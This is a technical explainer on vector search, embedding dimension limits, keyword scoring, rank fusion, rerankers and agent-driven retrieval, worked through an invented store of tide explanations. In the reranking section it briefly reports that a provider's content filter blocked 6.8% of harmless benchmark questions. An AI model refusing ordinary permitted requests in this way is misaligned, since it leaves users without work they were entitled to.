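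HNSW is fast and usually accurate, but it needs memory for the links (about 128 bytes per vector at a typical setting) and takes a long time to build. Many implementations at first only mark a vector as deleted and clean up the graph later, so an operator who replaces E2 should check that the old version has stopped appearing in results. A search can also miss a vector that few others link to. A longer candidate list makes this less likely but slows the search.

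Another method, the inverted file index (IVF), sorts the vectors into cells. A clustering algorithm picks, say, 1,000 centre points for a million vectors, and the index files each vector under its nearest centre. A search compares the question with the 1,000 centres, then scores everything in the ten closest cells, making about 11,000 comparisons instead of a million. The index is compact and quick to build, but a search misses any good match that lies just inside an unopened cell. Suppose the tide store had two cells, one for E1 and E2 and one for E3 and E4. A search that opened only the first cell would correctly return E2 and E1, but it would miss E4 if the system wanted three chunks. Opening more cells reduces these misses but takes more time. The software chooses the centres to fit the texts in the store at the time, so the cells become uneven as the subjects change.

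Product quantization saves memory by storing each vector in fewer bytes. The software cuts a vector of 256 numbers into 32 pieces of eight numbers. For each of the 32 positions, it clusters the pieces from all the vectors and keeps 256 typical patterns. It then replaces each piece with the number of the closest pattern, which fits in one byte. A vector shrinks from 1,024 bytes to 32, and the 85 gigabytes of newspaper embeddings would shrink to less than three. At search time, the software computes the dot product of each piece of the question's vector with each pattern for that position and stores the results in a table. It then scores each stored vector by adding 32 values from the table. The scores are approximate, so two similar chunks may swap places in the ranking or tie. Large systems often combine product quantization with IVF and then rescore the best few hundred candidates with the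 full vectors, if they have kept them.

The smaller the gap between the top two scores, the less rounding it takes to change which passage ranks first. In the tide example E2 leads E1 by 0.16, so any compression that shifts each score by less than 0.08 leaves E2 on top. In a large store the gap is often much smaller. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, point out that training compares the right passage only with a sample of negatives, so it doesn't ensure a gap between the top two passages in the full collection. They studied a related kind of compression, running the embedding model itself at lower precision, and found that models that kept their classification accuracy still changed 14% to 46% of their top search results.

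*Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026) reports how storing vectors from the embedding model BGE at lower precision affects retrieval. With full-precision vectors, the top five results included a relevant passage for 70% of 300 questions. With two bits per number, that fell to 60%. With four bits, on a different collection, the top document stayed the same for 94% of questions.

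An operator can measure the loss by running a few hundred real questions through both the exact search and the approximate one. *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (2026) uses a measure called Recall@1@k, the share of questions for which the exact nearest neighbour appears among the k results of the approximate search. It differs from recall@k, which counts relevant chunks. If the embedding model wrongly puts E1 first, an index that returns E1 still gets a perfect score on Recall@1@k, so an operator needs both numbers. If the approximate search often disagrees with the exact one, a longer candidate list, more cells or less compression can help. If the exact search itself returns the wrong chunks, changing the index settings won't help.

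### How many combinations fit in a space

Exact search can return the wrong chunks because the model placed the texts badly, or because no placement would work. The second possibility arises because some questions need several explanations at once. For example, "Why did the second high tide of the day flood the road during the storm?" needs E1 and E4 but not E2 or E3. The mathematical question is whether there is always a question vector that ranks exactly the right texts highest.

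Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) answered this in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, which was revised after its first release. Take n documents and one question for every possible set of k of them. Each document and each question is a vector of length 1 with d numbers. Suppose that for every set S there is a question vector u(S) that scores each document in S at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The number γ is the margin, and it provides room for noise and rounding. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k documents from n. Then

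C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The proof takes four steps.

1. Pick two different sets, S and T. Some document i is in S but not in T, and some document j is in T but not in S. The question for S scores i at least 2γ above j, and the question for T scores j at least 2γ above i. Adding these gives (u(S) − u(T)) · (v(i) − v(j)) ≥ 4γ, where v(i) and v(j) are the two document vectors.
2. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. Since v(i) and v(j) both have length 1, their difference has length at most 2. So u(S) − u(T) must have length at least 2γ, which means that any two question vectors are at least 2γ apart.
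3. Draw a ball of radius γ around each question vector. The balls cannot overlap, and since every question vector has length 1, they all fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin.
4. In d dimensions the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d. There are C(n, k) small balls, so C(n, k) × γ^d ≤ (1 + γ)^d. Dividing by γ^d gives the result.

Taking logarithms gives a lower bound on the dimension, d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ). Weller and colleagues use γ = 0.1, which they consider roughly typical of real models. A million documents then need at least 52 dimensions for all sets of ten, and at least 3,296 for all sets of 1,000, which is more than most search systems store per text.

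The larger figure, 3,296 dimensions, needs a correction because it assumes a margin that no embedding can achieve. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that in a large collection the score gap cannot exceed about 1/√k, however many dimensions there are. A margin of 0.1 means a gap of 0.2, which is impossible once k is above 25. With the largest margin possible for k = 1,000, Weller and colleagues' formula gives about 1,900 dimensions. The figure of 52 for sets of ten does not change.

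Wang and colleagues show that if the margin can be arbitrarily small, the number of dimensions needed grows only with k, not with the size of the store, and 2k + 1 are enough. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) calculates the margin that a known construction with 2k + 1 dimensions guarantees. For pairs chosen from 50,000 documents, it is about 7 × 10⁻²¹. Embeddings usually consist of 32-bit numbers, which round a score of ordinary size by up to about 10⁻⁷, so a margin that small would be lost to rounding.

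Bangachev and colleagues also found that the dimension needed for the best possible margin grows in proportion to k × log(n/k), so a store a thousand times larger needs only modestly more dimensions. They suggest this explains why embeddings with 768 numbers can be used to search 20 million passages successfully. Their result and Weller and colleagues' theorem both reflect that the required dimension grows much faster with k than with the size of the store.

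Very few stores need every combination. A help centre with 10,000 articles has almost 50 million possible pairs, but its users may need only a few thousand of them, mostly pairs on the same subject. An embedding that places related texts together serves those pairs well, but not the others. The theorem also requires every set to be retrieved without a mistake, and Weller and colleagues did not extend it to systems that may get some wrong. They add that it cannot predict which kinds of combination will fail. They are concerned about tasks that ask for arbitrary combinations, such as "novels from 1849 or by George Sand", and about agents that search with five conditions at a time.

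In the tide store, placing texts by meaning makes some pairs hard to retrieve together. With four texts and k = 2 there are six pairs, and a single dimension satisfies the bound. With the three-number embeddings above, each pair has a question vector that ranks it first. But the best one for E1 and E4 is (−0.64, −0.53, −0.56), which scores those two at −0.76 and the others at −0.83, a gap of 0.07, and it points away from every text in the store. If the four texts sat at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, every pair would have a gap of 1.15, but E1 would be no closer to E2, which is also about how many high tides a coast gets, than to E4.

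### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues wrote a test called LIMIT to see whether real models have this problem. Its 50,000 documents are short profiles of people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes. Its 1,000 questions have the form "Who likes quokkas?", and each has exactly two correct answers. All the answers come from the same 46 people, because 46 people form 1,035 pairs, just enough for each question to have a different pair. A smaller version of the test includes only those 46 profiles.

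A child could answer these questions with the profiles on the table. The embedding models did badly.

| System | Recall@100, 50,000 profiles | Recall@2, 46 profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embedding | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| E5-Mistral | 8.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (several vectors per text) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
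| BM25 (keyword search) | 93.6% | 97.8% |

Shortening the vectors lowered the scores. Promptriever's recall@100 fell from 18.9% with vectors of 4,096 numbers to 5.4% with vectors of 512. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every question correctly when given all 46 profiles and all the questions at once.

BM25, the standard formula for scoring keyword matches, did well because "quokkas" in the question matches "quokkas" in the profile. Weller and colleagues then replaced the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, so that "glasses" became "spectacles". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3 Embedding's fell by 38.9%, and BM25 ended up behind most of the embedding models. Keyword search over a tide store has the same problem when users write "flood" and the text has "surge".

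It is less clear that the number of dimensions explains the failure. When Weller and colleagues dropped the language model and adjusted the 46 profiles' vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough to get everything right, while the real models had up to 4,096. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, argue that the models fail mainly because they rarely see documents that are long lists of unrelated likes, and because the similarity they measure has little to do with whether a list contains an item.

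The two groups tested this by training on similar data and got different results. Weller and colleagues trained on profiles with other items, and recall@10 rose from almost nothing to at most 2.8%, so they rejected unfamiliarity as the explanation. S and colleagues split the LIMIT questions at random into a training and a test part, and recall@10 rose from about 1% to 40%. Some of the difference may come from the easier split, since the training and test questions came from the same set. But the training also reduced recall@100 on the ordinary search questions of MS MARCO by more than 40%, so tuning an embedding model to one unusual store can make it worse at ordinary search.

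S and colleagues also found that recall@10 fell by about 20% when they added a million unrelated passages to a collection of scientific abstracts. In a simplified mathematical model, the chance that an irrelevant text outscores the right one depends on the number of dimensions divided by the number of separate things each text mentions. A profile with 48 likes is therefore much more likely to be missed than one with two. This is also a reason to limit each stored explanation to one question.

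### Several vectors for one text

The obvious alternative is to keep more than one vector per text. In the approach that the ColBERT model introduced, the index stores a vector for every token, and the question also has one per token. The score is the Chamfer similarity, also known as MaxSim:

score(Q, X) = (1/|Q|) × Σ max (q · x), summed over the vectors q in Q, with the maximum over the vectors x in X

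Suppose an editor merged E1 and E4 into one article about tides and storms. A question whose vector points exactly towards E4 has a similarity of 1.00 with E4 alone, but only 0.76 with the average of the two vectors, scaled back to length 1. A half-relevant text with a similarity of 0.80 would then rank above the article. If the index kept both vectors and used the higher similarity, the article would still score 1.00. When the question is also split into parts, the score is the average of each part's best match anywhere in the text.

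On LIMIT, using several vectors per text improved results greatly but did not solve the task. Models that use several vectors also benefit far more from training. S and colleagues trained one, raising its recall@10 from 40% to 98%, while its recall on MS MARCO fell by only about 1%. Such models need more storage and time. E2 has 27 words, so it would need at least 27 vectors instead of one, and every comparison would involve all of them.

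Using several vectors per text is worth the extra complexity only if a single vector of practical length can't reproduce their scores. Jayaram (2026), in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings*, proved that for some sets of texts with up to m vectors each, a single vector needs at least (ε²m)^Ω(1/ε) dimensions to reproduce every score to within ε, where Ω(1/ε) means "at least some constant times 1/ε". If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/m, or to a power of it, the number of dimensions grows exponentially. *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (2026) gives a stronger bound of this kind. A Gemini-based agent system at Google found the proof of the stronger bound automatically, and the human authors verified it.

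Search doesn't need to reproduce scores, because only the order of the results matters. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single vector with a moderate number of dimensions still ranks every text correctly in Jayaram's hard case. The paper then constructs a case where a vector of moderate size fails. Each question combines m conditions, and a text can meet each condition in several ways, as in "explanations that cover (Pensacola or Mobile) and (the new moon or a storm)". With several vectors, the question has one per condition and the text has one per property. Taking the maximum over the text's vectors handles "or", and the average over the conditions reaches its full value only if every condition is met. The size of this representation grows with m to the sixth power, while a single vector that ranks all the relevant texts above the irrelevant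 ones needs a number of dimensions exponential in m.

The theorem is about growth, and its examples are very large. Even with two conditions, the construction describes each text by 772 million yes-or-no properties and includes a text for every combination of them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also wrote a practical test, ANDOR, with 50,000 invented products and shopping questions that combine conditions with "and" and "or". Models with several vectors scored two to ten times higher than models with one, and still about twice as high after training on the task. The gap also appeared within Jina v4, which learned to produce both kinds of embedding together, so differences in training are unlikely to explain it.

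### Positions that exist but no model finds

For ordinary search, the theorems may matter less than the difficulty of training a model to produce good question vectors. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) embedded the documents for 20 sets of search questions with an existing model and kept those vectors fixed. They then used the known right answers to search for the best possible vector for each question. On nearly all the sets, they found vectors that gave a recall of 95% or more, even with a small, old embedding model. The question vectors that real models produced rarely gave a recall above 50%, and often gave less than 25%.

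More training on the same kind of question did not close the gap. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that take reasoning to match with a document, a trained Qwen3 model reached 98% recall on its training questions and 25% on new ones. On LIMIT, it learned the training questions perfectly but got 7% on the others, although all the right profiles had appeared in training. A model with several vectors got 99.8%. This supports S and colleagues' view that a lack of dimensions is not why models fail on LIMIT. It also supports Weller and colleagues' finding that training a single-vector model on LIMIT helps little.

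Better training may not reach the 95% ceiling. When the answers are known, one can often find a direction in a space of 768 dimensions that ranks two documents above all the others, just as (−0.64, −0.53, −0.56) picks out E1 and E4. That direction may be unrelated to the meaning of the question, and a model given only the question may have no way to find it.

Wikum and colleagues proved that such a situation can occur. In their artificial task, each document has a code made of bits, and each bit of the right code depends on whether the question contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. The learner is not told which keywords affect which bit. Adding one word to a question can flip many bits and send it to a different document. A small neural network could do the task perfectly, but a learner that sees only averages over its training data needs exponentially many of those averages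 to do better than chance. Ordinary gradient training resembles such a learner under certain conditions. A method that examines the training examples one by one can solve the same task quickly by algebra. No real store works like the artificial task, so the proof shows a possible barrier but does not establish the cause of the measured gap.

Longer vectors improve search up to a point. Killingback and colleagues trained 13 models of different sizes with embedding lengths from a quarter of each model's internal width, or less for a few models, to 16 times that width. On questions like those in the training data, search quality improved with length along a power law, with diminishing gains. The curve closely fitted 12 of the 13 models on MS MARCO, but not the largest. Results were less predictable on legal questions and searches for research papers, and longer vectors made search worse on some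 of these tasks. Model size also matters, so an operator with a fixed budget has to weigh a longer vector against a larger model.

Some texts are hard to find whatever the question. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested how often a search using one subject's Wikipedia page would find a related subject. For instance, the page on Romanesque architecture should lead to a church in that style. For each search, they ranked the target against 799 unrelated subjects and counted it as found if it was in the top 50. Contriever, an older embedding model, found the target in about 11% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. More recent models did better, but all regularly missed some subjects. A related page is a much vaguer query than a real question, so these results do not show how often a real search would fail. The more useful finding is that a simple classifier could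 predict from an embedding alone how often its subject would be missed, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78.

An operator can therefore look for such texts before anyone asks about them. Taghavi and colleagues added background from Wikipedia to high-risk texts and indexed the expanded versions alongside the originals, which raised nDCG@10 by an average of 4.5 points across three tests. In the tide store, this would mean adding a second entry for E2 that names Pensacola and Mobile and is used for searching but never cited.

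When a question needs two explanations, splitting the question is simpler than using longer vectors or more of them. The system can split "Why did the second high tide of the day flood the road during the storm?" into a question about daily tides and a question about storms, and search for each. E1 ranks first in one search and E4 in the other, and neither search needs a vector that points away from every stored explanation.

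## Ranking the candidates

A system that splits a question into two searches gets two ranked lists, but it can insert only a few chunks into the prompt. The same happens when a system searches once by meaning and once by matching words. Many systems do both, because an embedding can miss an exact name or error code, and a keyword search can miss a synonym. The designer then has to decide how to score the matching words, how to merge the lists, and whether a slower model should reorder the result.

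### Scoring by words

The standard formula for keyword search, BM25, scores a text by adding up one amount for each question word t that the text contains:

score(question, text) = Σ idf(t) × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

idf(t) = log(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

- The weight idf(t), short for inverse document frequency, is larger for rare words. N is the number of texts in the store, and n is the number that contain the word. The 1 inside the logarithm is a common addition. Without it, a word found in more than half the texts would count against them.
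- tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text. The fraction rises with tf but never reaches 1. With k₁ = 1.2 and a text of average length, one occurrence gives 0.45, two give 0.63 and ten give 0.89, so repeating a word soon stops helping.
- k₁ sets how quickly that levelling off happens. Values between 1.2 and 2 usually work well.
- b, between 0 and 1, sets how much the formula discounts long texts. A long text may be wordy, which makes the discount fair, or it may cover more ground, which makes it unfair. Designers usually compromise with a value between 0.5 and 0.8.

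Suppose the user types "Why does the sea at Pensacola have only one high tide a day?" The software indexes each tide explanation with its title, treats "tides" and "tide" as the same word, and drops common words such as "why" and "one". That leaves "sea", "Pensacola", "high", "tide" and "day". No text contains "Pensacola". All four texts contain "tide", so its weight is only 0.105. "Sea", "high" and "day" each occur in one text and have a weight of 1.204.

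E1 contains "high", "tide" and "day" once each. It has 32 words, including its title, and the average is 30. With k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, the fraction for each word is 1 / (1 + 1.2 × 1.05) = 0.442, and the score is (1.204 + 1.204 + 0.105) × 0.442 = 1.11. E4 contains "sea" and "tide" and scores 0.65. E2 contains "tide" twice but no other query word, and scores 0.06. E3 contains only "tide", once, and scores 0.05.

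E1 ranks first because of its title, "Why most coasts have two high tides a day". BM25 ignores word order and meaning, so a title about two high tides matches a question about one high tide almost perfectly.

### Merging two rankings

A BM25 score has no fixed upper limit, while a cosine never exceeds 1, so adding the two would let whichever happened to be larger decide the order. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only the positions in each list:

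fused score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank), summed over the lists

Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed reciprocal rank fusion as a simple baseline, but it beat the methods they had meant to test against it. Across several collections, the merged list was on average 4% to 5% better than the best single system. They set the formula's constant to 60 in a pilot and noted that the exact value was not critical. The constant keeps one unusual system from dominating the result, because at 60 first place is worth only 1.6% more than second.

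The vector ranks below come from the invented embeddings in the previous section, and the keyword ranks follow from the texts themselves.

| Text | Vector rank | Keyword rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, two high tides on most coasts | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.03252 |
| E2, one high tide on the northern Gulf | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.03227 |
| E4, storm surge | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.03200 |
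| E3, larger tides at new and full moon | 4 | 4 | 1/64 + 1/64 = 0.03125 |

The wrong explanation, E1, wins narrowly. Changing the constant would not help, because E1 ranks first and second while E2 ranks first and third. The formula also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. The vector search scored E2 at 0.96 and E1 at 0.80, but a lead of 0.001 would have produced the same fused scores.

Some systems give the two lists different weights. In the tide example, E2 comes first only if the vector list has more than about two thirds of the weight. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave the vector list 60%, which would keep E1 first. They tested five search methods on 250 biomedical questions and averaged four quality scores for each method. Fusing vector search with BM25 scored 0.820, and vector search alone scored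 0.822.

Fusion helps most when each search finds relevant texts that the other misses. If one search is simply worse, as the keyword search is for this question, the fused ranking can be worse than the better search's list alone.

### Reading the question and the text together

An embedding model computes E2's embedding before anyone asks a question, so the embedding can't reflect what a particular question depends on. A reranker reads the question and the text in one input. The usual kind, called a cross-encoder, is a language model whose last layer outputs a single relevance score for the pair. Each word of the question can influence how the model processes each word of the text, so the model can compare "one high tide" with "two high tides" in E1, and "Pensacola" with "northern Gulf of Mexico" in E2. If the model has learned where Pensacola is, it can score E2 far above E1 and reverse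 the result of the fusion. Without that knowledge, it may do no better than the embedding model.

Rerankers can greatly improve a keyword ranking. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a cross-encoder reordered BM25's top 100 results and raised nDCG@10 from 0.49 to 0.71.

A reranker has to process every candidate again for each question, whereas an embedding can be computed in advance and reused. Gruber (2026), in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, tested a cheap new type of model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Using one of these models to judge whether each of 100 short passages was relevant cost $0.40 per 1,000 questions. At that rate, scoring a million passages would cost about $4 for a single question, so a fast search first narrows the store to a short list, often of 20 to 100 candidates, and the reranker scores only those.

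A longer list gives the reranker more chances to find a good text that the first search ranked low. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), however, answers improved only until the list reached about 30 documents on one set of questions and about 40 on another, then levelled off or got worse. That paper's reranker read all the documents in one input, which may have become too long for it.

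Comparing all the candidates in one request means sending the question only once, which halved the cost in Gruber's test on short passages. However, some models rely on the order in which the candidates arrive. When Gruber shuffled them on one test set, the nDCG@10 of Drex Max v1.1 fell from 0.525 to 0.180, while the score of Google's Gemini Decision 1 barely changed. Gruber argues that this does no harm in practice, because the first search has already sorted the list. That is true on average, but for the tide question fusion has put E1 first, and a model that relies on the given order is likely to leave it there.

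Language models that write out a ranking also sometimes return no usable result, as happened in 3.1% of calls in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A cross-encoder always returns a score, and so do the models in Gruber's test unless the provider refuses the question. Google's content filter blocked 6.8% of the questions in that test, although all came from harmless public test sets.

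The best of these models matched the best commercial rerankers in the test, with an average nDCG@10 of 0.540. Reranking 1,000 questions cost $1.27 with Perplexity Decider v1.2, $2.84 with Voyage Rerank 3 and $5.05 with Cohere Rerank 4 Pro. The new models did better on questions that take reasoning to match with a text, while the dedicated rerankers did slightly better on a standard mix of search tasks. Prices and rankings are changing quickly, since the first model of this type appeared only in September 2026.

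The reranker's input also has to include the part of the text that contains the answer. In Gruber's tests on German documents of about 8,400 tokens, every reranker limited to the first 1,024 tokens ordered them worse than a good first search had. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, most ordered them better than the embedding search. An operator who reranks whole articles should check where the software cuts them off.

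### Scoring token by token

ColBERT and similar models, which keep a vector for every token, need more computation than a single-vector embedding and less than a cross-encoder. The software computes the text's vectors in advance, as with an ordinary embedding. ColBERT then finds the best match in the text for each token of the question and adds up the scores. The formula in the previous section averages them instead, which puts the texts in the same order for any one question. If each word were one token, comparing the 13-word Pensacola question with the 27 words of E2 would take 351 small comparisons, while a single-vector search takes one. A cross-encoder would run a whole neural network on the pair.

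Token-by-token scoring retains more detail than a single vector, which is why such models did so much better on the LIMIT test. But each text vector is still computed without the question. The vector for "two" in E1 may be close to the vector for "one" in the question, since both are numbers used in similar sentences, and E1 would then score higher because of the word that makes it the wrong answer. A cross-encoder can learn that the difference matters. Token-by-token scoring is therefore useful for searching a large store more carefully than single vectors allow, or for ordering a list too long for a cross-encoder.

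### Relevance is not the same as answering

Rerankers learn or are given a definition of "relevant", and these definitions differ. The labelling instructions in *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (2026) warn against accepting a passage that is "related to the query" but doesn't answer it. E1 fails that test. Gruber asked whether a passage "contains information that answers, supports or contradicts" the query. E1 could reasonably pass that test, because two high tides a day contradicts what the user says about Pensacola.

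A reranker judges each chunk on its own, or picks the single best one, but an answer may need several chunks. Bal and Puhan had a cross-encoder choose ten chunks from the top 30 of a vector search. Compared with the vector search's own top ten, the share of relevant chunks rose from 0.809 to 0.852, but coverage of the information needed for the answer fell from 0.887 to 0.852. The uncertainty ranges overlap on both measures, so neither change is certain. The pattern is still plausible, because ten relevant chunks may repeat the same point and almost all the test questions needed information from several passages.

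Better ranking scores do not guarantee better answers either. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which found the large gain over BM25, also compared answers written from the top five chunks. It found that 58.2% were correct when a cross-encoder chose the chunks, and 65.2% when the plain vector ranking did. An operator who adds a reranker should compare the answers as well as the rankings, using questions from the actual store.

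### Matching claims to earlier fact-checks

The search for earlier fact-checks is one of the best-measured cases of finding stored explanations. Politicians repeat claims and old rumours come back, so a fact-checker wants to know whether somebody has already investigated a claim before spending hours on it. *That is a Known Lie* (Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a ranking task, in which the earlier fact-checks that help verify a new claim, or part of it, should be placed above all the others.

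One dataset contains 768 pairs from the website PolitiFact, each linking a sentence from a debate or speech to a claim that PolitiFact had already checked. The store held 16,636 checked claims. Some pairs share few words. For "Hillary wants to give amnesty", the matching entry is that Hillary Clinton "wants to have open borders". In a sample of 100 pairs, 48 could not be matched by comparing the wording.

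BM25 nevertheless did better than the embedding models of the time. It put a correct fact-check first for 49% of the test claims when it searched the full articles, and for 38% when it searched only the one-sentence summaries of the checked claims. The best embedding model that searched the summaries reached 36%. The full articles, which explain the verdicts, probably worked better because they contain more of the words people use when they repeat a claim.

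Shaar and colleagues then trained a reranker on the scores and ranks from both methods. It could learn how much weight to give each kind of match, but it did not process the claim and the article together as a cross-encoder does. Reordering BM25's top 100 raised the share of correct first results from 49% to 54% on PolitiFact. On a second set, built from tweets and the fact-checking site Snopes, reordering the top 50 raised it from 56% to 69%. Longer lists did not further improve the average rank of the correct fact-check. The test sets had only 154 and 200 pairs, so the smaller gain comes from only a few claims.

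Embedding models have since improved. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with about 272,000 fact-checked claims and more than 4,000 new test posts from social media. The measure was success@10, the share of posts with at least one correct fact-check among the first ten results.

| Track | BM25, on English translations | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Post and fact-check in the same language | 81.2% | 96.0% |
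| Post and fact-check may be in different languages | 60.3% | 85.9% |

The size of the store probably explains some of the variation between languages. The winning team reached 100% in Malay, where it had 686 claims to search, and 91.6% in English, where it had about 145,000.

It is less clear whether extra ranking stages help. In the same-language track, one team took the top 50 results from an embedding model, had a large language model rerank them, and merged the two rankings by reciprocal rank fusion. It scored 93.8%. Another team used a single embedding model, trained further on the competition's data, without a reranker. It matched that score and was ahead by more than one point when languages differed. Peng and colleagues conclude that the results don't show whether additional stages generally help.

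In a related 2026 contest, teams had to find the scientific paper behind a social media post. According to *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a combined keyword and vector search placed a correct paper in the top five for 65% of the development posts, and reranking the list with a language model raised this to 73%. The team's cross-encoder overfitted to the development data, so its gains there were misleading. Rerankers therefore need to be tested on questions that were not used to tune them.

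With a success@10 of 96%, a person or model still has to pick the right fact-check from ten candidates, most of which may concern a different claim. The metric also counts only the links that fact-checkers recorded. Peng and colleagues found many missing links in the original data and filled in some. About 15% of the recorded links depend on an image or video that a text search can't read.

### Letting the model direct the search

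An agent writes its own searches, so plain text search is more useful to it than to a fixed pipeline that searches with the user's words. If a search for "Pensacola" finds nothing in the tide store, the agent can try "Gulf" next.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared two search tools used by the same agents. The agents answered 116 questions about long stored conversations, each with 39 to 66 past sessions to search. One tool, grep, named after the Unix command, returned passages that matched a text pattern written by the agent. The other searched embeddings and reranked the results. The researchers tried ten pairings of a model with an agent program, the software that gives the model its instructions and runs its searches.

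When the program put the results directly into the model's input, text search beat vector search in all ten pairings. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in a program called Chronos had the widest gap, answering 86.2% of questions correctly with text search and 62.9% with vector search. The narrowest gap was 76.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two questions. When the program instead wrote the results to a file for the agent to open, vector search won five of the ten. Using text search, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex program scored 93.1% when it received the results directly and 55.2% when it had to open the files.

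The agent program affected scores about as much as the search tool did. With text search and direct results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent program.

With 116 questions, each is worth almost a percentage point, and a score of 86% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The 23-point gap for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is too large to be chance, but a gap of two questions could easily be. Ten wins out of ten are weaker evidence than they seem, because every pairing answered the same questions.

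Two other problems weaken this comparison. The Chronos runs began by giving the model 15 vector search results, even when the agent could then use only text search. A second experiment in the same paper also appears to use the same setting, but its results were different. There Claude Opus 4.6 got 94.0% in Claude Code, 17 points higher than before, and 89.7% in Chronos with text search. Vector search in Chronos now did better than text search, at 92.2%. So the order of the two programs may not be stable, and the size of the text search advantage isn't reliable.

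Sen and colleagues limit their claim to this type of task. Many of their questions ask for an exact date, number or stated preference, which a text search can find word for word. A text search can miss an explanation, because a person who needs E2 may describe the effect without using any word from E2.

Subramanian and colleagues' keyword agent reached 91% of a standard system's answer correctness. The agent could search repeatedly, while the standard system ran one vector search and inserted the top five chunks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of keywords from the effect of repeated searching. The agent's relative performance also varied with the documents. It matched the standard system on technical papers about a blockchain platform but reached only 80% of the standard system's correctness on a set of personal essays, where the wording is probably harder to guess. On a set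 of company financial reports, the agent did better than the standard system, but both got less than half the answers right.

Du, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A-RAG*, come closer to separating the two effects. They gave an agent a keyword search, a vector search over single sentences, and a tool for reading a whole chunk. Both searches returned short excerpts, so the agent could decide what to read in full. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need facts from several passages, GPT-5-mini answered correctly as follows:

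| System | Correct answers | Tokens retrieved per question |
|---|---|---|
| One vector search, no agent | 52.8% | 5,387 |
| Agent with vector search only | 66.2% | 56,360 |
| Agent with all three tools | 74.1% | 5,663 |

Letting the model search repeatedly raised its score by 13 points but required ten times as much text. Adding the other tools raised the score by another eight points and removed almost all of the extra text. Removing only the keyword search lowered the score by 1.5 points, and removing only the vector search lowered it by 4.7. On the other four question sets, neither removal lowered it by more than 1.5 points. The older GPT-4o-mini improved by 7.5 points from the first system to the third, compared with 21 for GPT-5-mini.

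Du and colleagues read the first 100 wrong answers on MuSiQue. Most came from errors in reasoning across several searches. In the most common of these errors, the agent had read the right chunk but other material distracted it. An agent can therefore find E2 and still answer from E1.

These experiments justify trying an agent with plain text search, especially when the answers are exact names, dates or figures. They also suggest that an agent gains more from being able to search again than from any one search tool. But the experiments are too small, and their results depend too much on the surrounding program, to show that embeddings are unnecessary for searching stored explanations.

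### Choosing a method and measuring it

The choice should depend on a test with a few hundred real questions, for each of which an editor has marked the stored explanations that answer it. Two numbers are enough for most decisions. The first is recall@k:

recall@k = relevant chunks in the top k / all relevant chunks in the store

It is the right measure for the first search, which only has to get the good chunks onto the list. It ignores their order, so a second number is needed for the reranker. The usual one is nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain:

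DCG@k = Σ gain(i) / log₂(i + 1), summed over the positions i from 1 to k

nDCG@k = DCG@k / DCG@k of the best possible order

The gain is 0 for an irrelevant chunk and 1 for a relevant one, or higher if the editor grades relevance. Each chunk's gain is multiplied by 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, and 0.5 in third. For the Pensacola question, only E2 is relevant.

| Ranking | Order | Recall@1 | Recall@2 | nDCG@4 |
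|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | E1, E4, E2, E3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Vector | E2, E1, E4, E3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fused | E1, E2, E4, E3 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Fused, then reranked correctly | E2, E1, E4, E3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

An operator averages these figures over all the questions. The scores depend on the editor's labels as much as on the formula. If the editor gave E2 a gain of 2 and E1 a gain of 1 for sharing the question's topic, the fused list would score 0.86, and most of the error would no longer show in the score. Editors should therefore give credit only to explanations that answer the question.

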